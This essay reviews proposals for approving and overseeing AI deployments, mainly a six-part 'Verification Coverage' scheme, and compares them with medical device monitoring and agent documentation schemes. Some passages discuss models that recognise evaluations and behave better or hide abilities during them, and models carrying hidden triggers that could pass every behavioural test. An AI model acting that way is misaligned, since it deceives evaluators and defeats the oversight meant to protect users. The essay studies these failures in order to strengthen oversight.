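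About half of the consultants developed a new shoe for a neglected market in 18 steps that included proposing ideas and drafting a press release. Those with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more of the steps and worked about 25% faster, and graders rated their answers about 32% higher.

The others had to advise a company on which of its brands had the most potential, using a spreadsheet of financial data and notes from interviews with company insiders. The spreadsheet looked complete, but the notes contained details that changed the answer, and GPT-4 tended to miss them.

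| Group | Correct advice | Average time | Coherence, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 84.5% | 38 minutes | 5.9 |
| GPT-4 | 70.6% | 31 minutes | 6.9 |
| GPT-4 and course | 60% | 26 minutes | 7.3 |

Across both GPT-4 groups, consultants were 19 percentage points less likely to give correct advice. The graders who scored coherence did not know the right answer, and they rated advice written with GPT-4 higher even when it was wrong. Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026) attributes the lower accuracy to over-reliance, since the consultants tended to trust GPT-4's analysis and follow it to the wrong conclusion. The course may have made this worse, although the difference between the two groups could be due to chance.

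The consultants used GPT-4 as it stood at the end of April 2023, and a current model might well identify the details in the notes. The researchers also tested the brand case in advance and revised it until GPT-4 had difficulty with it, so the experiment shows that such tasks existed in 2023, but not how common they were.

Newer models are still uneven, though. The GPT-6.2 models beat GPT-6 Astra at unfamiliar games but more often failed to mention a missing file. The first premise therefore seems sound, and it may require approvals narrower than the "domain" Konrad and colleagues write of authorising. GPT-4 helped the consultants on one assignment and did harm on the other, but both were ordinary consulting work, so a licence for consulting would have covered both.

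However, the premise that ability varies does not rule out basing approval on a model's internals. A regulator could accept the premise and still demand an explanation of those internals for every use, so Konrad and colleagues need the second premise to exclude that option.

### How far a model is like a surgeon

Konrad and colleagues want institutions for AI similar to those that oversee surgeons. A surgeon passes examinations, practises under supervision and joins a professional register. Afterwards others monitor her results, patients can sue her, and a professional body can withdraw her licence. Nobody has to understand her brain before she may operate. Konrad and colleagues argue that requiring people to understand a model's mechanisms is a different standard from the one for people, not a stricter version of it.

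The comparison with surgeons fails in several places, even though the proposal doesn't claim that a model thinks like a surgeon. Examiners test a surgeon on a small selection of problems and assume she can handle many related ones, because human skills tend to go together. According to the first premise, a model's skills often don't. The stronger the evidence from the consultants' experiment, the less an examination can establish about a model. One remedy is to approve narrower uses and test each more thoroughly, which costs more.

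A model that recognises a test may behave better during it than afterwards, or hide an ability. Konrad and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Needham and colleagues in which Gemini 2.5 Pro distinguished transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. It scored 0.83, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.92 for people. To address this problem, Konrad and colleagues propose involving many kinds of evaluators and reporting their disagreements. That should expose a careless or biased evaluator, but it would not help much against a model that recognises every evaluator's tests.

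*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) identifies two further problems. A surgeon's skills change slowly, but the risk from an AI agent changes whenever someone updates its model, adds a tool or alters its access rights. Faults can also spread, because a bad setting on a shared platform affects every agent built on it, whereas a careless surgeon harms only her own patients.

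Finally, a surgeon has reason to be careful because she could lose her licence. Konrad and colleagues put similar pressure on the "deployer of record", the organisation named as responsible for a particular use. This works well when that organisation can prevent the harm. The benefits office can replace an old leaflet, but if the fault is in the weights of a model it only licenses, it can do little except add checks or stop using the model.

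The comparison is good enough to show that an institution can reasonably approve something it does not fully understand. But it also suggests that an approval for AI should be narrower than a surgeon's licence, expire sooner and require new tests after every significant change.

### Six components and the weakest one

Konrad and colleagues turn their proposal into a measure called Verification Coverage. Each of its six components addresses a different way a deployment can fail.

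| Component | Question | Suggested evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Domain Coverage | How much of the real use falls within the approved purpose? | Share of queries inside the declared scope |
| Verifier Strength | Can somebody check the outputs? | A check for each output, and the accuracy of those who check |
| Monitoring Maturity | Would anyone notice failures or a decline after launch? | A statistically valid surveillance plan |
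| Accountability Clarity | Who is responsible? | A named party in the deployment's record |
| Contestability | Can affected people get reasons and appeal? | A documented route, with response times and outcomes |
| Revocation Readiness | What would make the organisation restrict or withdraw the system? | Thresholds, a named decision-maker, and the time taken to act |

The check can take three forms. Formal checks are decisive within their own rules, as when software verifies a mathematical proof. Empirical checks rely on observations, such as clinical trial results or crash statistics. Institutions such as courts and appeal bodies check decisions about people's rights or livelihoods.

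For a deployment *d*, each component *v<sub>i</sub>(d)* is 1 if it is present and sufficiently documented, and 0 if it is not. The weakest component determines the result:

VC<sub>min</sub>(*d*) = min *v<sub>i</sub>*(*d*), for *i* = 1 to 6

Suppose the benefits office reforms both uses of its model. The letters to claimants now have all six components, so their values are (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1). The average and VC<sub>min</sub> are both 1.

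The chat window answers only housing questions and displays the current rule beside each answer, so that claimants can compare the two. A named manager is responsible, claimants can appeal, and the office has promised to switch the window off if more than 2% of its answers are wrong. But nobody examines the answers after launch, so the values are (1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1). The average is 5/6, or about 0.83, but VC<sub>min</sub> is 0, so the office may not use the window.

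This result is sensible because the missing component also disables another. If nobody counts wrong answers, nobody will know when they exceed 2%, so nobody can keep the promise to switch the window off. An average treats monitoring as one missing part out of six. A weighted average could hide the gap further, since an office that gave monitoring a weight of 5% would score 0.95. Konrad and colleagues allow a weighted average for convenience, but only alongside the six separate values.

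When the components take only the values 0 and 1, the formula just means that a deployment needs all six. A score of 1 allows the responsible institution to consider the deployment, but the institution can still refuse it if the remaining risk is too high.

Konrad and colleagues want the measure to appear beside capability scores in model cards and on leaderboards, but this conflicts with their own argument. The benefits office's model scores 1 in one deployment and 0 in the other, so the six values belong in a document about the deployment, such as Consult's entry in the British register.

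### Monitoring approved medical devices

Konrad and colleagues use medicine to show that an established approval system can be incomplete. The FDA authorises AI devices whose mechanisms people only partly understand, but there is little evidence of what happens after approval. They cite a 2024 review by Muralidharan and colleagues, which found that only 62 of 692 approved AI devices (9.0%) had a prospective study for post-market surveillance, one designed in advance to follow the device in use.

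Elsewhere, Konrad and colleagues describe the same 9% as the share of devices with a surveillance plan, and argue that their rule would block authorisation of devices without one. But a manufacturer can have a plan without a study, or monitor a device without mentioning it in the approval documents. The figure is good evidence that manufacturers rarely document this kind of follow-up, though it does not establish that the other 630 devices would fail the test.

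*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* covers devices that the FDA had cleared by July 2023. It found reports of harm or malfunction after sale for 5.2% of them and recalls for 5.8%, which is lower than for other devices cleared by the same route. The AI devices may have been safer, or fewer people may have looked for their failures, and better monitoring would help to tell which.

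Konrad and colleagues also rated the rules in five fields as high (H), medium (M) or low (L) on each component.

| Field | Domain | Verifier | Monitoring | Accountability | Contestability | Revocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | H | H | L | H | M | M |
| Credit | H | M | L | H | H | M |
| Employment | H | M | M | M | M | L |
| Autonomous systems, infrastructure | M | M | H | M | L | M |
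| Criminal justice | M | L | L | H | L | L |

The patterns are plausible. American lenders must give specific reasons when they refuse credit, but the public usually can't see whether a lender's model is getting worse. New York City requires a bias audit of hiring tools, yet a rejected applicant has no meaningful way to appeal, and employers can keep using a tool even if the audit finds a disparity. Makers of driverless cars must report certain crashes, but pedestrians have little opportunity to challenge the system.

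Every field has at least one L, so if an L counts as 0, the rule would withhold approval in all five, including for devices that doctors already depend on. Konrad and colleagues reasonably present the table as a guide to what needs repair next, but they do not explain what should happen to existing systems in the meantime. The ratings are also their own judgments about laws and common practice, so a lender that monitors its model closely without being required to could still pass.

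### Objections and replies

Critics may object that nobody can approve a general-purpose model for a single domain. Konrad and colleagues reply that training a model for general use does not permit every use of it, and that whoever puts it to a particular use needs approval for that use. This argument is convincing for the benefits office and the hotel chain, but harder to apply to a public chatbot that people ask about headaches, contracts and homework. If the chatbot's developer declares that its scope includes everything, Domain Coverage no longer restricts anything, because every query is in scope.

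The number of approvals could also become unmanageable. Hsu and colleagues report that 20,000 employees are building agents at the bank BNY alone. If each employee built one agent and each review took an hour, the bank would need about ten full-time reviewers for a year. Hsu and colleagues suggest assessing the shared platform once, including the most that any agent on it can do, and letting each agent's document refer to that assessment. Verification Coverage would probably need something similar.

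Open weights make enforcement harder, because anyone can download the model. Konrad and colleagues accept this, but they place the duty on whoever builds the model into consequential work. A regulator can find and inspect a hospital, but it can't easily find an anonymous person who runs the model at home to write fraudulent letters, and that person will not apply for approval. The proposal could therefore govern the legitimate use of open models, but misuse would require other measures.

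The most serious objection is that a model with hidden aims might pass every test. It might contain a hidden trigger, like the sabotaged coding model. Konrad and colleagues agree that looking inside the model is plausibly the most direct way to detect this. But they reply that the 53-point gap in the triage experiment shows that understanding a problem does not give anyone control over it.

Even if one accepts the figure, that reply misses the point, because an institution that finds a hidden trigger can refuse approval without correcting the model.

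*Position* (2026), a paper on the limits of behavioural testing, argues that documented procedures, such as traceable tests and incident reports, can adequately support some safety claims, but not claims that something is absent, such as "this model has no hidden trigger".

Konrad and colleagues concede that internal evidence is necessary where it is the only reliable signal, but none of the six components specifically requires it. An office could therefore score 1 with a sabotaged model and discover the sabotage through its monitoring only after the harm had begun. The proposal could fix this by requiring that, for uses where a hidden trigger would be disastrous, somebody with access to the weights has inspected that version of the model. The developer or an outside laboratory could do this once for all deployers. Current methods could not prove that the model was safe, but a bad finding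 would be a good reason to refuse approval.

On false precision, Konrad and colleagues point out that an organisation cannot make up for a missing component by improving another, and they require it to publish all six values. The main weakness of a score that can only be 0 or 1 is that somebody has to decide when a component is "sufficiently documented", and an organisation that wants approval will aim for the least that counts. A monitoring plan that staff follow every week and one that they have never opened could both score 1.

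### What the proposal leaves open

Yes-or-no scoring also discards information. Domain Coverage starts as a share of queries, and Konrad and colleagues do not say what share is enough for a yes. If 94% of questions to the chat window are about housing, an assessor could defend answering yes or no.

*AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) had proposed a graded alternative a few months earlier. It scores a deployment from 0 to 100 on each of risk, alignment with intended goals, effects on third parties, human control and auditability. Each score has to reach a threshold set for the country and the type of use, so a regulator could require a higher score for human control from a medical system than from a filing assistant. A single score below its threshold still blocks approval. For dangerous uses, the lower end of each score's margin of error must also reach the threshold. The scores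 are hard to justify, because a 71 for alignment looks like a measurement even when it mostly reflects an assessor's opinion.

Neither scheme solves the problem of outputs that nobody can check. Konrad and colleagues would refuse autonomous use in such cases but allow the system to advise a named person who makes the decision. If that person cannot check the advice either, naming her establishes whom to blame but does not make the advice safer.

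The proposal's largest gap is the lack of trials. Konrad and colleagues have not scored a real deployment or reported a test of whether two assessors would give the same deployment the same values. They also have no evidence that deployments with all six components cause less harm. A modest trial could begin with 40 deployments in hospitals and public offices. Two assessors would score each one separately, and researchers would count serious errors over the following year. The researchers would have to look equally hard for errors in every deployment. Otherwise, those with good monitoring would appear the worst because more of their errors would be found.

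### Other documents for deployments

Other researchers have designed documents that address some of the same topics in more detail. *Policy Cards* (Mavračić, 2025) proposes attaching a file of machine-readable rules to a deployed AI agent. Each rule allows an action, denies it or refers it to a person. In the banking example, the agent may pay a familiar payee up to £2,000 if the customer's identity checks are in order and the risk score is low. For a new payee, it must refer payments of £1,000 or more to a person, and it may never pay anyone on a sanctions list.

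The card also specifies what to log and for how long, which is 90 days in the bank's case. Software can block a release if the card is incomplete. The benefits office could write a rule that denies any answer based on a leaflet from an earlier year, which would have prevented the mistake about the $400 limit. The rule would be most reliable if separate software enforced it, since a model given the rule may not follow it.

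Such rules need to be written carefully because they can leave gaps. None of the three payment rules in the paper's example covers a £3,000 payment to a familiar payee with no warning signs, so a bank would need a default for anything the rules miss. Mavračić gives worked examples for banking, medical triage and defence, and lists adoption by institutions as future work.

Agent Reliability Profiles, which Hsu and colleagues propose for banks and other financial firms, come closer to a full description of a deployment. A profile identifies the agent's model version, surrounding software, tools, access rights and owner. It also includes a testable claim that the agent works reliably with a stated degree of autonomy, in a stated setting, given its permitted and prohibited actions and the listed controls.

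The profile's level depends on the evidence. At Level 1 the firm only describes the agent, at Level 2 the firm has tested it, and at Level 3 an independent assessor has tested it. Each of the four parts of the claim has its own level, and the profile's overall level is the lowest of the four. An agent with levels (3, 3, 1, 3) has a Level 1 profile. This follows the same principle as VC<sub>min</sub>, but readers can see how good the evidence is as well as whether it exists.

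Hsu and colleagues are also stricter about human review. If a firm claims that a person approves every important action, its records must show that reviewers take time and sometimes edit or reject a proposal. If the reviewers approve everything by reflex, the firm must classify the agent as more autonomous. Hsu and colleagues suggest planting harmless wrong proposals to see how many the reviewers catch.

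A profile becomes void after a material change, such as a new setting, a more consequential type of action, the loss of an important control, or a new model that could behave differently. In both worked examples, it also expires after a month. These rules would prevent a firm from relying on tests of an old model after switching to a new one, provided the supplier announces the change. OpenAI did not announce in advance that it was retraining GPT-4o.

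The profile leaves explainability out of scope, so an investigator would still need a log to explain a particular answer.

Pathak (2026), in *TRACE*, does try to measure explainability over time. The measure, called explainability debt, is the share of a system's decisions for which no available method produces a good enough explanation:

debt = sampled decisions without an adequate explanation / all sampled decisions

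If 115 of 500 sampled decisions lack an explanation, the debt is 0.23. An explanation scores well if a few factors account for most of the prediction, if two methods rank the factors similarly, and if similar decisions get similar explanations from week to week. An explanation could meet all three criteria and still be unfaithful, and a customer might not understand it.

Pathak applied the measure for a year to a bank's fraud detector, whose accuracy stayed at about 98% while the debt rose from 0.11 to 0.23, a useful warning that accuracy alone may not reveal a decline in explanations. Pathak also claims to have predicted from the trend, six months ahead, when the debt would pass its limit of 0.25, but the published scores never reach 0.25. They rise by about 0.0024 a week, not the 0.008 Pathak reports, which would have brought the debt to about 0.52 by the end of the year. The detector was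 also not generative AI, and Pathak leaves a version for language models to future work.

| Proposal | What it records | Use so far |
|---|---|---|
| Verification Coverage | Whether six conditions for approval are present | Ratings of five fields, no deployments |
| Policy Cards | What an agent may do, must log and must refer to a person | Worked examples |
| Agent Reliability Profiles | The setup, its limits, the evidence and what voids it | Two invented examples in a working draft |
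| TRACE | The share of decisions without an adequate explanation | One fraud detector for a year |

Hsu and colleagues have the clearest plan for finding out whether their document works. Two institutions would first describe the same deployment, to see whether their descriptions use the same words. Firms would then write profiles of real agents, record how much effort that takes, and test whether the agents match their profiles. Under the plan, the project could stop if the profiles take too much effort or don't help anyone make a decision.
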